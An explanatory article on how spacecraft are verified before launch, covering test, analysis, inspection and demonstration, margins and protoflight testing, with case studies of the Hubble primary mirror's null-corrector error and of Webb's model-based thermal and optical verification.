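# Verifying spacecraft that cannot be tested in the environment where they must work

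## How a spacecraft is shown to be ready before launch

Spacecraft verification means showing, before launch, that a spacecraft will survive the journey and do its job. Engineers shake the hardware, heat and freeze it in airless chambers, measure it, and run computer models of whatever they cannot test. Makers of cars and aircraft do much the same, but they finish by driving or flying a prototype. A complete one-off spacecraft first enters its working environment on the mission itself, where usually nobody can reach it if something jams.

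Space is hard to reproduce on the ground because its conditions occur together. It is airless, sunlit surfaces run hot while shaded ones drop far below freezing, and nothing has weight. A lander must also work in another planet's air and gravity, and on its ground. Laboratories can produce most of these conditions one at a time, but rarely all together around a full-size spacecraft. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope, launched in December 2021, has a sunshield about as large as a tennis court. The side facing the Sun is near room temperature, while the telescope on the other side must stay at 55 kelvin (−218 °C) or colder. Menzel, Davis and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The Design, Verification, and Performance of the James Webb Space Telescope* that it was impractical to test the flight performance of the whole observatory, a problem its engineers had recognised very early.

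Engineers verify a system by showing that, as built, it meets its written requirements. They validate it by showing that it will do what its users need in its real environment. The glossary of NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) defines verification as proof that a system has been "designed and built right" and validation as proof that it is the "right system". A spacecraft can pass verification and still fail if a requirement is wrong. For example, if a hinge is required to work at −50 °C but will be at −80 °C in flight, a flawless test at −50 °C verifies the hinge, but it may still freeze shut in flight. Engineers also validate computer models, by showing that they predict measurements well enough for their purpose.

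### Four methods and one hinge

Engineers verify a requirement by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration, and often by several of these. In a test, they operate the hardware under controlled conditions and compare the measured result with a required value. In an analysis, they calculate or simulate the result. In an inspection, they examine or measure the hardware without operating it. In a demonstration, they operate the hardware to see whether it works, with little or no instrumentation. Goddard's glossary lists only test, analysis and inspection under verification, but many engineers count demonstration as a separate method.

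Take an invented requirement: a spring-driven hinge must swing a solar panel open and latch it at −50 °C.

Analysis comes first, because it needs only drawings. Under NASA Goddard's *General Environmental Verification Standard (GEVS) for GSFC Flight Programs and Projects* (2021), the centre's handbook of environmental tests, engineers work out the panel's full path. They check that it clears neighbouring parts, that the hinge can withstand the jolt when the panel stops, and that the spring has more than enough torque to overcome the worst friction. In its simplest form, the torque margin is the available torque divided by the product of the resisting torque and a safety factor, minus one. If the spring supplies 3 newton-metres, friction and a stiff, cold cable resist with 1, and the safety factor is 2, the margin is 3/2 − 1 = 0.5. Any margin above zero passes, but it must still be above zero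 at the end of the hinge's life.

Once the hinge is built, technicians check that every threaded fastener has its locking feature and measure the gaps around the moving panel. NASA Goddard wants those gaps checked on the finished hardware because thermal blankets can expand into space that the drawings show as empty.

The test takes place in a thermal vacuum chamber, which is airless and kept at the temperatures expected in space. The crew supports the panel so that its weight neither helps nor hinders the hinge. NASA Goddard's guideline is to keep the remaining gravity load below 10 percent of the operating loads. The crew then opens the hinge under three sets of conditions. One run uses the most likely conditions. A low-energy run combines conditions that slow the hinge, such as high friction and a stiff cable, to show that it still opens. A high-energy run combines those that speed it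 up, to show that nothing breaks when the panel hits its stop.

Finally, technicians fit the hinge to the complete spacecraft and release the panel again in an ordinary room. This demonstration is meant to find installation mistakes, such as a cable routed across the hinge line or small errors in several parts that together cause a jam. It does not show that the hinge will work at −50 °C. If anyone later removes the hinge, the team repeats the demonstration after refitting it.

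The methods depend on one another. The torque calculation needs a friction value that only a cold test can supply. The cold test reveals little about how somebody later bolts the hinge to the spacecraft, and the demonstration checks the bolting, but at the wrong temperature. A project therefore keeps a matrix that lists the method, procedure and result for each requirement.

A hinge like this is often a single-point failure, meaning an item whose failure alone can end or cripple the mission. A spacecraft can carry a second radio, but designers can seldom give a panel a backup hinge. On missions that carry backups, NASA Goddard asks teams to identify the single-point failures that remain, reduce the risk of each, and make sure senior managers know about them. Teams also have to check that each backup is separate from the main system, because a spare circuit is little use if its wires run beside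 the main ones and the two can short together.

### Levels of assembly

Engineers tested the hinge alone in the cold and demonstrated it on the whole spacecraft. They call these stages of construction "levels of assembly". Parts, such as resistors, connectors and bolts, make up a unit, such as a battery, a motor or a box of electronics. Units make up a subsystem, such as the power system or a scientific instrument. Very large projects group subsystems into elements before joining them into the spacecraft. For example, Webb's telescope and the spacecraft body that carries it were separate elements.

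NASA Goddard prefers to test the complete spacecraft in conditions as close to flight as possible, because only the complete spacecraft has all the connections between units. But these tests often put little stress on individual units. When forty units with different temperature limits share a chamber, the test must stay within the limits of the most delicate one, so sturdier units never reach the temperatures that would expose a weak joint. Faults found at this stage are also the most expensive to repair.

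Goddard wants ordinary, non-cryogenic flight hardware to go through at least twelve hot and cold cycles in vacuum. Preferably, a unit completes eight cycles alone and four more as part of the spacecraft. Goddard chose this number to stress solder and glue enough to reveal hidden defects, not to match the number of cycles expected during the mission. Each hot or cold stage lasts at least 4 hours for a unit, 12 for a subsystem and 24 for a spacecraft. By launch, flight electronics should have run for 1,000 hours, and the spacecraft should have completed its last 350 hours of operation without a failure, including at least 200 hours in vacuum.

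When a spacecraft does not fit in any test chamber, Goddard's fallback is to run a thermal balance test on each element. Engineers hold the element in simulated hot and cold conditions until its temperatures settle, compare them with the thermal model's predictions, and correct the model. They then combine the corrected models to calculate temperatures for the whole spacecraft. Webb relied on this procedure, and on similar ones for optics, vibration and stray light, more than any earlier NASA astrophysics mission had.

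### Qualification, acceptance and protoflight tests

A test can check whether a spacecraft's design is sound or whether a particular copy follows that design. Engineers check the design with qualification tests, which subject a prototype that will never fly to conditions harsher than they expect in flight. They check the copy with acceptance tests, which are milder and mainly reveal workmanship errors, or mistakes in building the hardware. A model of the design cannot reveal these errors because it describes the hardware as designed.

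Building a prototype to throw away makes sense for a fleet of satellites, but many scientific missions build only one spacecraft. For these, Goddard normally uses protoflight testing, in which the hardware that will fly also serves as the prototype. Engineers test it at the higher levels used for qualification, but for the shorter times used for acceptance, so that testing uses up less of its life.

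| Test | Qualification, on a prototype | Protoflight, on the only copy | Acceptance, on later copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural load | 1.25 × limit | 1.25 × limit | 1.0 × limit |
| Random vibration | limit + 3 dB, 2 minutes per axis | limit + 3 dB, 1 minute per axis | limit, 1 minute per axis |
| Simulated shock | 1.4 × limit, twice per axis | 1.4 × limit, once per axis | limit, once per axis |
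| Temperature beyond the allowable flight range | 15 °C | 10 °C | 5 °C |

The "limit" in this table is a statistical estimate of the highest level that engineers expect in flight. For random vibration, NASA Goddard defines it as a level that a flight has at least a 95 percent chance of staying under, estimated with 50 percent confidence. About one flight in twenty would exceed a limit set at that minimum. The extra 3 decibels double the power of the vibration, which raises its typical acceleration by a factor of about 1.4.

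### Margins

Those added degrees and decibels are margins. A margin is the difference between what a design can do or withstand and what engineers predict it will have to.

Temperature limits show how margins add up. Suppose the thermal model predicts that a hinge will reach −45 °C in the coldest case of the mission. Goddard's thermal engineers first allow 5 °C for error in the model, so the cold end of the allowable flight range, where the hinge must still work, is −50 °C. The protoflight margin adds 10 °C, so the hinge is tested at −60 °C. A prototype that will not fly would be tested at −65 °C, and a later copy at −55 °C. The protoflight test is therefore 15 °C colder than the prediction, give or take 2 °C because the crew can only hold the chamber temperature to that tolerance.

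Goddard's standard bases the allowable temperature range on what the hardware can withstand, even if the predicted temperatures are milder, so a hinge that can withstand −70 °C should be tested at −80 °C. However, a summary table elsewhere in the standard measures the 10 °C margin from the predicted temperature. Someone who took that table literally would test the same hinge only to −55 °C if its predicted low were −45 °C.

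For structures, the margin is a factor of safety, which engineers apply to the limit load when they calculate strength. NASA Goddard uses 1.25 against permanent bending of metal and 1.4 against breaking under steady load. For composite materials, the factor against breaking is 1.5. The 1.25 matches the test level, so a sound structure should come through its test without bending permanently. If a project skips the strength test and relies on calculation alone, the factors for metal rise to 2.0 against permanent bending and 2.6 against breaking. Goddard does not allow this for composites or beryllium. The strength of a composite depends on how well the particular piece was made, so Goddard does not accept tests of sample strips or of a similar structure in place of testing the piece itself.

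Vibration tests also have a minimum level, meant to expose poor workmanship. If a launch is gentle enough, shaking a unit at 3 decibels above the expected level might not crack a bad solder joint. Goddard's engineers reviewed a large database of tests on electronics and found that units shaken below a certain level failed more often in other tests and in operation. Every electronic unit is now shaken at that level or higher, however gentle its launch.

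Projects hold a different kind of margin in mass and power. NASA Goddard calculates the mass margin by subtracting the spacecraft's predicted mass from the maximum allowed, then dividing by the current estimate. If the estimate is 1,000 kg, the designers expect 120 kg of growth and the rocket can lift 1,300 kg, the margin is (1,300 − 1,120)/1,000, or 18 percent. The margin must exceed 15 percent when the project settles its requirements, 10 percent at the preliminary design review, 5 percent at the critical design review and 2 percent when assembly begins. After that it may fall to zero. The power margin must exceed 25 percent at the start and 5 percent at the end. For very cold equipment, cooling capacity must exceed the estimated heat by 100 percent in the first studies and by 33 percent at launch. Webb's engineers had to work out further margins.

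Engineers reduce these reserves as they learn more about the spacecraft. Once they have weighed the hardware, they no longer need an allowance for uncertainty in its mass. They keep the test margins for heat and vibration unchanged until launch because they learn little about flight conditions by building the spacecraft.

### Test as you fly

A margin helps only if the test resembles the flight. "Test as you fly" is the principle of testing the flight hardware and software in the configuration, sequence and environment of the mission. NASA Goddard applies it at every level of assembly because a setup that differs from flight can hide a fault. For example, if technicians trigger the hinge's release from laboratory equipment, they may never discover that the spacecraft's own electronics cannot do it. Goddard therefore wants the flight electronics to drive every deployment at least once before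 launch.

Reversed signs are another classic error. A spacecraft that senses a drift to the left must push itself to the right. If somebody swaps two wires, the sensor and thruster can each pass their own tests, but the finished spacecraft will spin faster with every correction. Engineers find this error by feeding the sensor a known motion and checking which way the thruster responds, preferably with an independent observer present.

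No project follows the principle completely. Solar panels rarely go into the chamber with the rest of the spacecraft, because they are too big when open and block the view of other surfaces when folded. Fuel tanks stay empty for safety. Some equipment cannot unfold under its own weight, and some cannot run at certain pressures without sparking. At Goddard, the verification plan lists each requirement that the team cannot test, describes the substitute tests or analyses, and assesses the remaining risk. Representatives of the engineering divisions then review the exceptions together. Each exception must be accepted separately, and a team that discovers another during testing has to raise it while there is still time to act.

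NASA's earlier wording was that all Goddard missions "shall" test as they fly, with formal waivers for exceptions. The 2025 edition uses "should" and replaces the waiver with a discussion of risk, which leaves more to the judgement of the people involved. Under either wording, the list includes only the differences that someone has noticed.

Many exceptions come from the limits of test facilities. The table below rates how closely ground equipment can match flight conditions. The ratings are based on NASA Goddard's descriptions of chambers and shakers and on Menzel and colleagues' account of Webb.

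| Condition | Match on the ground | Means and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Good | Chambers pump down to about a hundred-millionth of sea-level air pressure |
| Heat and cold around one unit | Good | Heaters, nitrogen and liquid helium cover about 20 to 375 kelvin |
| Launch noise and vibration | Good | Most shakers push in straight lines and cannot rotate the item |
| Sunlight and a planet's heat | Partial | Lamps and warm plates stand in; a lamp's spectrum differs from the Sun's |
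| Weightlessness | Partial | Supports can carry a panel, but gravity still pulls on liquid in cooling pipes |
| Air at the surface of Mars | Partial | Chambers can match the pressure around an instrument |
| A very large observatory, unfolded, hot on one side and cold on the other | None | Engineers test the elements and join the models |
| A complete landing on another planet | None | Engineers test the stages separately |

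### When the environment itself is uncertain

All the margins above start from an expected value, such as a predicted temperature or a limit load. For a launch, engineers have measurements from earlier flights and can check whether the data fit the statistical curve they assume. They have far less data for the upper atmosphere of a planet where few spacecraft have landed, so they cannot tell whether adding 25 percent to a poor estimate is enough. It may also be unclear which direction is worse. A cold hinge gets worse as it gets colder, but a lander can fail in thin air because it slows too little, or in dense air because the forces on it grow too large. Its designers therefore cannot simply test "beyond" the expected condition. They also cannot make the lander strong enough for every possibility, because more strength adds mass.

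In a Monte Carlo analysis, engineers run a simulation many times, each time drawing the inputs at random from their assumed ranges. For a landing, these inputs might be air density, wind, parachute drag and the slope of the ground. Engineers use the share of runs that end safely to estimate the chance of success, and examine the failed runs to find which combinations of inputs cause failure. If the true air density lies outside the assumed range, no run will include it, and no number of runs will reveal a type of failure that the simulation doesn't model.

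In a worst-case analysis, engineers set the most influential inputs to their most harmful plausible values together and check that the design still works. Menzel and colleagues describe how Webb's team did this for the sharpness of the telescope's images. The team simulated extreme turns from hot to cold attitudes, gave the materials the properties they would have at the end of the mission, and assumed that all six reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn the telescope, would vibrate in step. Six equal vibrations in step are six times as strong as one, while six with random timing are typically about 2.4 times as strong. The assumption therefore gave a good deal of protection against errors in the model, but only errors in quantities that the team had thought to include.

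A worst-case figure is a poor forecast because the worst conditions seldom all occur at once. Webb's engineers therefore ran separate analyses, using realistic conditions and the properties of new materials, to predict how the telescope would behave as it cooled and turned in its first months. They later compared these predictions with flight data.

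## Hubble's mirror and the faulty measuring device

The tests described so far rely on accurate measuring equipment. The device used to measure the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror was faulty, and two other instruments gave results that conflicted with its readings while there was still time to act.

The space shuttle carried Hubble into orbit in April 1990. The telescope's specification required 70 percent of a star's light to fall within a circle 0.1 arcseconds in radius (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In orbit, that much light filled a circle 0.7 arcseconds in radius, and moving the smaller, secondary mirror did not correct the blur. NASA set up a board of investigation under Lew Allen, director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report*, Allen, Angel and colleagues (1990) traced the fault to a measuring device at the Perkin-Elmer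 Corporation, the Connecticut company that had polished the primary mirror between 1978 and 1981.

### Polishing against a template made of light

Opticians shape a large mirror by measuring it, polishing away a little glass where the surface is too high, and measuring again. They measure with an interferometer, which splits a laser beam, sends one half to the mirror and back, and overlays it on the other half, the reference. The two halves cancel where they arrive out of step, producing light and dark bands called fringes. Straight, evenly spaced fringes mean the returning light matches the reference. A bend one fringe wide means the surface is off by half a wavelength, because the light covers the extra distance twice, once on the way to the mirror and once on the way back.

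This works directly for a spherical mirror, because light from the centre of the sphere meets every part of the surface at a right angle and goes back the way it came. But a spherical mirror makes poor images, because light from its edge comes to a focus closer to the mirror than light from its middle, a fault called spherical aberration. Hubble's 2.4-metre primary mirror therefore had to be a hyperboloid, which is slightly flatter than a sphere towards the edge. Even a perfect hyperboloid gives curved fringes in the simple test.

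Opticians solve this problem with a null corrector, a set of small lenses or mirrors placed between the interferometer and the large mirror. It bends the light so that each ray should strike the desired surface at a right angle. Su (2016) explains in *How Hubble Space Telescope failed* that light from a correct mirror then retraces its path and produces straight fringes. The optician polishes the mirror until the fringes are straight, so the null corrector is in effect the template for the mirror's shape.

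The usual kind of null corrector is refractive, made of lenses. Perkin-Elmer concluded that this kind would not be precise enough for Hubble and designed a reflective one instead, with two spherical mirrors less than 26 centimetres across and a "field lens" less than 3 centimetres across. Its designers could calculate the template from the dimensions of the three parts and the distances between them. To meet the specification, those distances had to be accurate to 10 micrometres. The designers left openings in the sides so that technicians could remeasure the distances at any time. The design helped Perkin-Elmer win the contract.

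### How the lens came to be 1.3 millimetres out of place

Perkin-Elmer had already built such a device for a 1.5-metre demonstration mirror. Engineers adapted it for Hubble by giving it a new field lens and changing the spacings, using three measuring rods made of Invar, a metal that barely expands when it warms.

The rod used to position the field lens was about 58 centimetres long. One end had to sit at the lower mirror's centre of curvature, and the lens had to meet the other end. To position the first end, the operator focused a beam of light at the centre of curvature and looked for the interference pattern that appears when the rod's rounded, polished tip reflects the beam back on itself. The beam had to strike the middle of the tip, so Perkin-Elmer fitted a cap over it with a small hole in the centre. The cap had a non-reflecting coating, which was meant to ensure that only the rod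 reflected light.

Some of the cap's coating had broken away beside the hole. Allen and colleagues concluded that the operator had picked up the reflection from this bare patch instead of from the rod. The top of the cap stood 1.3 millimetres beyond the rod's tip, so the rod was out of position by that amount.

When the technicians brought the field lens up to the far end of the rod, the adjusting screws ran out of travel. They inserted spacers to gain more room, and the lens ended up 1.3 millimetres too far from the lower mirror, or 130 times the tolerance.

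Nobody measured that distance again. It was longer for Hubble than for the demonstration mirror, and Perkin-Elmer had made the longer rod in one piece, which would not fit into the assembled device. A two-piece rod would have solved the problem in principle.

The account of the cap is a reconstruction, since the records that would confirm it are missing. Investigators re-enacted the procedure with the original equipment and found the mistake "quite easy, even probable". The spacing error is much more certain because the device was still at the top of the test tower in 1990, undisturbed, according to NASA, nine years after the mirror tests. The board let nobody move or dismantle it, as it was the best surviving evidence of the shape of the mirror, which was by then in orbit.

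The investigators began with three possible causes: the field lens was in backwards, it was made of the wrong glass, or the spacing was wrong. They thought a spacing error highly unlikely because the method for setting the spacing was so precise. They inspected the lens, measured its focal length, and ruled out the first two causes. Then they measured the spacing with light and again with a physical rod, and the results agreed to within 0.1 millimetres. They also found a fringe photograph from June 1982 in an employee's notebook. A photograph taken with the same set-up in July 1990 was virtually identical, so the device had not shifted between the two dates.

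### The size of the flaw

The height of such a mirror's surface at a distance r from its centre is approximately

r²/(2R) + (1 + K) × r⁴/(8R³)

R is the radius of curvature at the centre. The conic constant, K, describes how the curve departs from a sphere. It is 0 for a sphere, −1 for a paraboloid and below −1 for a hyperboloid. If K is wrong by a small amount ΔK, the height is wrong by about ΔK × r⁴/(8R³).

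The design called for K = −1.0022985 and R = 11.04 metres. Allen and colleagues estimated that the mirror as built had a K of −1.0132. Burrows (1991), in *Hubble Space Telescope optics*, gave the value that the designers of the corrective optics adopted, −1.0139 ± 0.0005, and found it consistent with four independent methods of measurement. That value makes ΔK −0.0116. At the edge r is 1.2 metres, so r⁴ is 2.07, 8R³ is about 10,765, and the error is −2.2 micrometres. Lallo (2012), in *Experience with the Hubble Space Telescope*, puts its size at about 2.3 micrometres, and the K estimated by Allen and colleagues would make it 2.1.

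The minus sign means the edge was too low, so the mirror was too flat there. The surface rises by about 65 millimetres from centre to edge, so 2.2 micrometres is an error of about one part in 30,000. The error grew with the fourth power of the distance from the centre, so halfway out it was only a sixteenth as large.

This is an enormous error for a telescope. Reflection doubles the error in the path of the light to 4.5 micrometres at the edge. Refocusing can spread the error between the middle and the edge but cannot remove it. The secondary mirror blocks the central third of the diameter, so the standard formula for the root-mean-square error remaining at the best focus is 4.5 × (1 − 0.33²)²/(6√5), or 0.26 micrometres. That is 0.4 of a wavelength ("0.4 wave") of the red laser light used in the tests, which agrees with the board's figure and is ten times the allowed error. Yet at the final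 test, the mirror had fitted its template to better than 0.014 wave.

### Why the mirror passed its test

Perkin-Elmer used the reflective null corrector both to guide the computer-controlled polishing machine and to verify the finished surface. Let D be the shape that the designers wanted, e the error in the template, and M the shape of the mirror. The fringes then record M − (D + e). Polishing drives that difference towards zero, which makes M equal to D + e. The acceptance test measures the same difference, so its result is zero for any value of e. Straight fringes therefore could not show whether the corrector's lens was in the right place.

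Repeating the measurement would not have helped, because averaging reduces random scatter but not a constant error. More reviewers would not have helped either if they looked only at the same data. George Rodney, who was NASA's head of safety and quality and sat on the board, reports in *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned* that NASA's own engineers assessed a set of fringe photographs midway through the work, and that the photographs seemed to confirm Perkin-Elmer's methods.

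The test did show that the surface was extremely smooth and followed the template closely. In a paper published four years before launch, Montagnino (1986) described how Perkin-Elmer checked the finest ripples separately by comparing small areas of the mirror with precision test plates, and measured defects of about 0.002 micrometres. The error in the overall curve was a thousand times larger, and the acceptance plan included no second instrument to measure it.

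A second null corrector would have had its own error, e′. Measuring the finished mirror with it would have given the difference between the two errors, e − e′. A nonzero result would have shown that at least one device was wrong, but not which one. A result of zero would have been reassuring only if the two errors had different causes. If technicians had spaced both devices with the same capped rod, both might have had the same error, and the result would have been zero even though the mirror was the wrong shape.

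Testing a null corrector as a complete unit was known to be difficult, so Perkin-Elmer planned to certify this one by measuring its components and spacings very carefully. Optical Research Associates, the consultants NASA hired for the investigation, judged the reflective device the logical choice if the project was going to use only one. They added that checking it against the refractive device would have shown discrepancies too large to ignore.

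### The measurements that disagreed

Perkin-Elmer did own two other null correctors, and it used both. It just did not use them to check the shape of the mirror.

| Null corrector | Purpose | Perkin-Elmer's view of it | Findings in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective | Final polishing and acceptance | "Certified" | Template wrong by about 0.4 wave |
| Refractive | Early polishing; later, the curvature near the mirror's centre | "Uncertified" | Accurate to 0.02 wave |
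| Inverse | Aligning the reflective device | "Uncertified" | Accurate to 0.14 wave |

The inverse null corrector imitated the reflection from a perfect primary mirror. Technicians placed it beneath the reflective device at the beginning and end of every test session. It should have produced straight fringes, but from February 1981 onwards the fringes were curved in the pattern of spherical aberration, and no alignment would straighten them. Staff blamed a spacing error inside the inverse device. They were partly right, since investigators later found a mistake in its design calculations, but the aberration in the fringes was about three times as large as the device's possible error.

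The second warning came in May 1981 from the refractive null corrector. The team used it to measure the exact curvature at the centre of the finished mirror, which the reflective device could not measure because its own mirrors had central holes. The photograph from this test showed clearly curved fringes across the mirror, but the procedure required straight fringes only near the centre, and the operators were to ignore the rest. In 1990 several people analysed the same photograph by computer and found 0.4 wave of spherical aberration. Perkin-Elmer had discounted the refractive device as the less precise of the two, though it was accurate enough to detect an error one-twentieth the size of the mirror's.

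Staff probably had an earlier chance to catch the error. When the mirror moved from Perkin-Elmer's plant in Wilton to the one in Danbury for final polishing, they compared measurements from the refractive device with those from the reflective one. The mirror was still rough, with an error of about one wave, and the surviving data are unclear, so it is hard to say how visible the discrepancy was. Someone should also have questioned the spacers under the field lens. A NASA representative remembered approving them through a formal review, but investigators found no paperwork for it.

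The underlying mistake was to confuse precision with trustworthiness. Perkin-Elmer believed that only the reflective device could measure to 0.01 wave, and so ignored coarser measurements. But a measurement can reveal a gross error if it is only a little finer than the error. The labels "certified" and "uncertified" made matters worse. Allen and colleagues found that nobody had defined the terms and that no document certified the reflective device. According to Rodney, quality inspectors had watched the final assembly of the refractive null corrector and signed for it, but he found no evidence that any had watched the assembly of the reflective one.

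Some of the staff were deeply worried and took their concerns to the head of measurement and the division manager, but the concerns went no further. In 1981, an internal review led by the assistant programme director also recommended a second test, by another method, to uncover "some gross error such as an incorrect null corrector". Rodney found no record of a reply, and nobody carried out the test. When polishing ended, Perkin-Elmer dropped the final review of the data and reassigned the team to save money.

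### The missing test of the whole telescope

An end-to-end test would have caught the flaw without anyone choosing between null correctors. In the standard version, a point of light at the telescope's focus travels backwards through the optics and leaves as a wide parallel beam. A flat mirror reflects the beam back, and the telescope should focus it to a sharp point again. Testing the full aperture to Hubble's specified accuracy would have required a flat mirror as wide as the primary mirror and about as accurate. Checking the flat in one measurement would have required a spherical mirror about 15 percent larger than the flat. Allen and colleagues put the cost at roughly that of the telescope's whole optical assembly.

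Perkin-Elmer and NASA reasoned that if each mirror had surpassed its own specification, only an equally accurate test could add information, and they could not justify the cost of one. This reasoning holds for small errors but not for large ones, which the board thought a much less severe test would have caught.

The size of the focus error supports the board's conclusion. At a focal ratio of 24, a path error of 4.5 micrometres at the edge makes light from the edge focus 16 × 4.5 micrometres × 24², or about 41 millimetres, away from where light from the centre does. The internal reviewers of 1981 had proposed two inexpensive tests for such errors. One was a Hartmann test, in which a mask with many holes divides the light into narrow beams and the optician checks where each beam lands. The other was to reflect light off a flat mirror only 12 inches (30 centimetres) across after the two telescope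 mirrors had been assembled.

Perkin-Elmer tested the assembled telescope several times through an aperture about a third of a metre wide, but only to check whether the focus was in the right place. The staff apparently thought that such a small part of the mirror could not give a reliable measure of its shape. The telescope was also lying on its side, so gravity distorted it. The board said only that careful analysis of the test data might have revealed the problem. A Hartmann test of the mirror alone would have been more likely to reveal it, because the mirror could have stayed on the 128 supports that had carried its weight evenly during polishing.

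NASA could have made a further check with existing optics. It was worried enough about the primary mirror to have Eastman Kodak make a spare. Kodak tested the spare with a refractive and a reflective null corrector, both different in design from Perkin-Elmer's, and the mirror matched both. Either company's mirror or instruments could have been used to check the other's, but the two were fierce competitors that exchanged little technical information, and NASA did not require a comparison.

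### Locked doors and thin oversight

The board was harshest about Perkin-Elmer's Optical Operations Division, which it said had made the mirror behind closed doors. The company's best optical scientists had designed the null correctors but did not follow their use. The designer of the reflective and inverse null correctors told the board that he had never been up the tower to see the equipment working. A technical advisory group recognised that relying on one instrument was risky, and knew that other telescopes of Hubble's type had suffered from spherical aberration, yet it did not ask for the data. Perkin-Elmer had also classed the reflective null corrector as ordinary test equipment, so it did not get the documentation and review that flight hardware received, even though any error in it would end up in the flight hardware.

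Quality staff had little chance of noticing the fault. A combination lock kept them out of the room where engineers assembled the device, and Perkin-Elmer's own quality manager learned of the assembly only when the finished unit moved to the test tower. There, the quality representative had to stay on an intermediate level, mainly to make sure that nobody dropped anything on the mirror. The stated reasons for the exclusion were company secrets and classified military work nearby. Rodney found these unconvincing because the quality manager held the necessary clearances, and concluded that the real concern was the delay that inspections would cause. The board agreed that the military project had not prevented NASA from monitoring the work.

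Access alone might not have been enough. NASA had one resident quality representative for two plants that worked around the clock, and he had no training in optics. His superiors told him to leave the measurement area to the engineers. Most written procedures did not describe a correct result, so an inexperienced inspector could not have told good fringes from bad ones. Until 1982, Perkin-Elmer's own quality organisation reported to the project manager, who was responsible for the schedule.

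NASA had approved the plan to rely on a single device. Its Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which ran the project, was expert in rockets and large engineering programmes. According to *The Hubble Space Telescope*, a chapter of *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the centre, Marshall had less experience in optics than its rival Goddard and, when it sought the job, no astronomers with doctorates. "We were not telescope manufacturing people," its former engineering director recalled. Marshall's managers preferred to settle problems at the lowest possible level and saw raising one at a formal review as a sign of bad management. In 1981 and 1982 they also faced soaring costs, serious trouble with the guidance sensors and a real prospect of cancellation. In the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Builder to Share Blame in Final Report on Hubble Flaws*, John Mangus, a member of the board, linked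 the flaw partly to the management climate that had led to the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986.

NASA was slow to change how it tested. In September 1991 the Los Angeles Times' *Test-Program Flaws Plague NASA, Probe Finds* reported that federal investigators still considered the agency's testing fragmented and poorly supervised, even for the new camera that was to help correct Hubble's vision. Luckily, the faulty device had survived intact and its measurements agreed with the images from orbit, so designers knew precisely what error the corrective optics had to cancel. Astronauts installed those optics in 1993.

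Telescope makers learned the technical lesson more quickly, and Webb's engineers later planned independent optical cross-checks. One method replaces the large mirror with a computer-generated hologram that reflects light as the correct mirror would, so opticians can test the null corrector before using it. The builders of the Sloan survey telescope in New Mexico used this method, and *The 2.5 m Telescope of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* cites Hubble's untested null lens as a warning. *Certification of null correctors for primary mirrors* (1994) reports hologram tests of three null correctors for 3.5-metre mirrors at the University of Arizona. Two had the correct conic constant to within 78 parts per million, a margin about 150 times smaller than Hubble's error. The test of the third was inconclusive because a manufacturing error had left large flaws in the holograms.

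## Webb's cold performance, predicted from tests of its parts

NASA could have tested Hubble's optics end to end but decided not to pay for it. It hardly had that choice with Webb. A realistic test would have needed a chamber that could hold the unfolded sunshield, about 21 by 15 metres, heat parts of its sunlit side to 400 kelvin (127 °C), keep the telescope behind it at 55 K or colder, and leave room for the equipment that supports the structures against gravity. According to Menzel and colleagues, engineers could not have converted any existing chamber to do this.

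Webb's primary mirror is 6.6 metres across and consists of 18 hexagonal segments of beryllium, a light metal. Beryllium changes shape as it cools, so the makers measured each segment cold and then repolished it to have the correct shape at its working temperature, which left it slightly misshapen at room temperature. Gravity also bends the segments and the frame behind them, so even a cold mirror has a different shape on the ground than in orbit. According to *Verification approach for large, complex optical systems*, by Barto, Atkinson and colleagues, a direct test of the telescope's sharpness would have required a very cold chamber with a temperature stable to within 0.1 K, and either a flat mirror 6.6 metres wide that worked in the cold or some other source of parallel light.

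### Where the engineers divided the observatory

Engineers split Webb into a cold half and a warm half for testing. The cold half, the telescope with its four instruments, went to Chamber A, an Apollo-era chamber at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston. The test ran for about 100 days in 2017, partly because the crew had to cool and warm the hardware slowly to keep contamination off critical surfaces. Hurricane Harvey struck during the test, and the crew nearly ran out of liquid nitrogen. The crew had rehearsed with a stand-in called the Pathfinder, made of two spare mirror segments, a spare secondary mirror and a copy of the centre of the frame.

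The warm half, consisting of the spacecraft body and the sunshield, was tested in a more conventional chamber at Northrop Grumman, the prime contractor, in California. The sunshield had to be folded to fit, so the test could not measure how well it blocks heat when open.

A full-size open sunshield would have filled so much of any available chamber that heat from the walls would have spoiled the measurements, so engineers tested a one-third-scale model. The smaller size exaggerated conduction relative to radiation by a factor of three, because reducing every dimension to a third reduces the area that radiates heat to a ninth, but reduces the heat conducted along a strut only to a third. An even smaller model would have reduced the error from the walls but increased the error from conduction.

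That left the "core", the crowded space between the telescope and the spacecraft body, where many of the worst heat leaks are. It includes an insulated compartment of electronics that stays at room temperature on the cold side of the sunshield and gives off up to 230 watts. Designers put the electronics there because connecting them from the spacecraft body would have taken up to 10 metres of cable, which could have added electrical noise. *Lessons learned from systems engineering on the James Webb Space Telescope* (Menzel, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes two full-size tests of the core. In the first, engineers used an early mock-up to find out whether they could model the core adequately and get it cold enough. In the second, they used measurements from a close copy of the final design to validate the thermal model.

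### Joining the models

Engineers predicted how turning the telescope would affect its images by running a chain of models. A thermal model with nearly 98,000 points gave the temperatures before and after the turn. A structural model with 7.5 million elements converted those temperatures into tiny bends and shifts, and an optical model converted these into wavefront error, the root-mean-square distance by which a light wave departs from its ideal shape. A larger wavefront error means a blurrier image. Other chains covered vibration, pointing and stray light. A full cycle took about four to six months.

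The test data entered the chain indirectly, because conditions in a chamber differ from those in flight. Engineers built a separate model of each major test, including the chamber and the supporting equipment, and used it to predict the results beforehand. When a measurement disagreed with the prediction, they had to decide whether the fault lay in the test, the assembly of the hardware or the model. They then applied any correction to the flight model as well. *Thermal Model Performance for the James Webb Space Telescope OTIS Cryo-Vacuum Test*, by Yang, Glazer and colleagues, reports that the model of the Chamber A test predicted the schedule and the hardware's response very well. It examines two possible sources of the model's shortcomings, its simplified shapes and the way surfaces radiate differently as they get colder.

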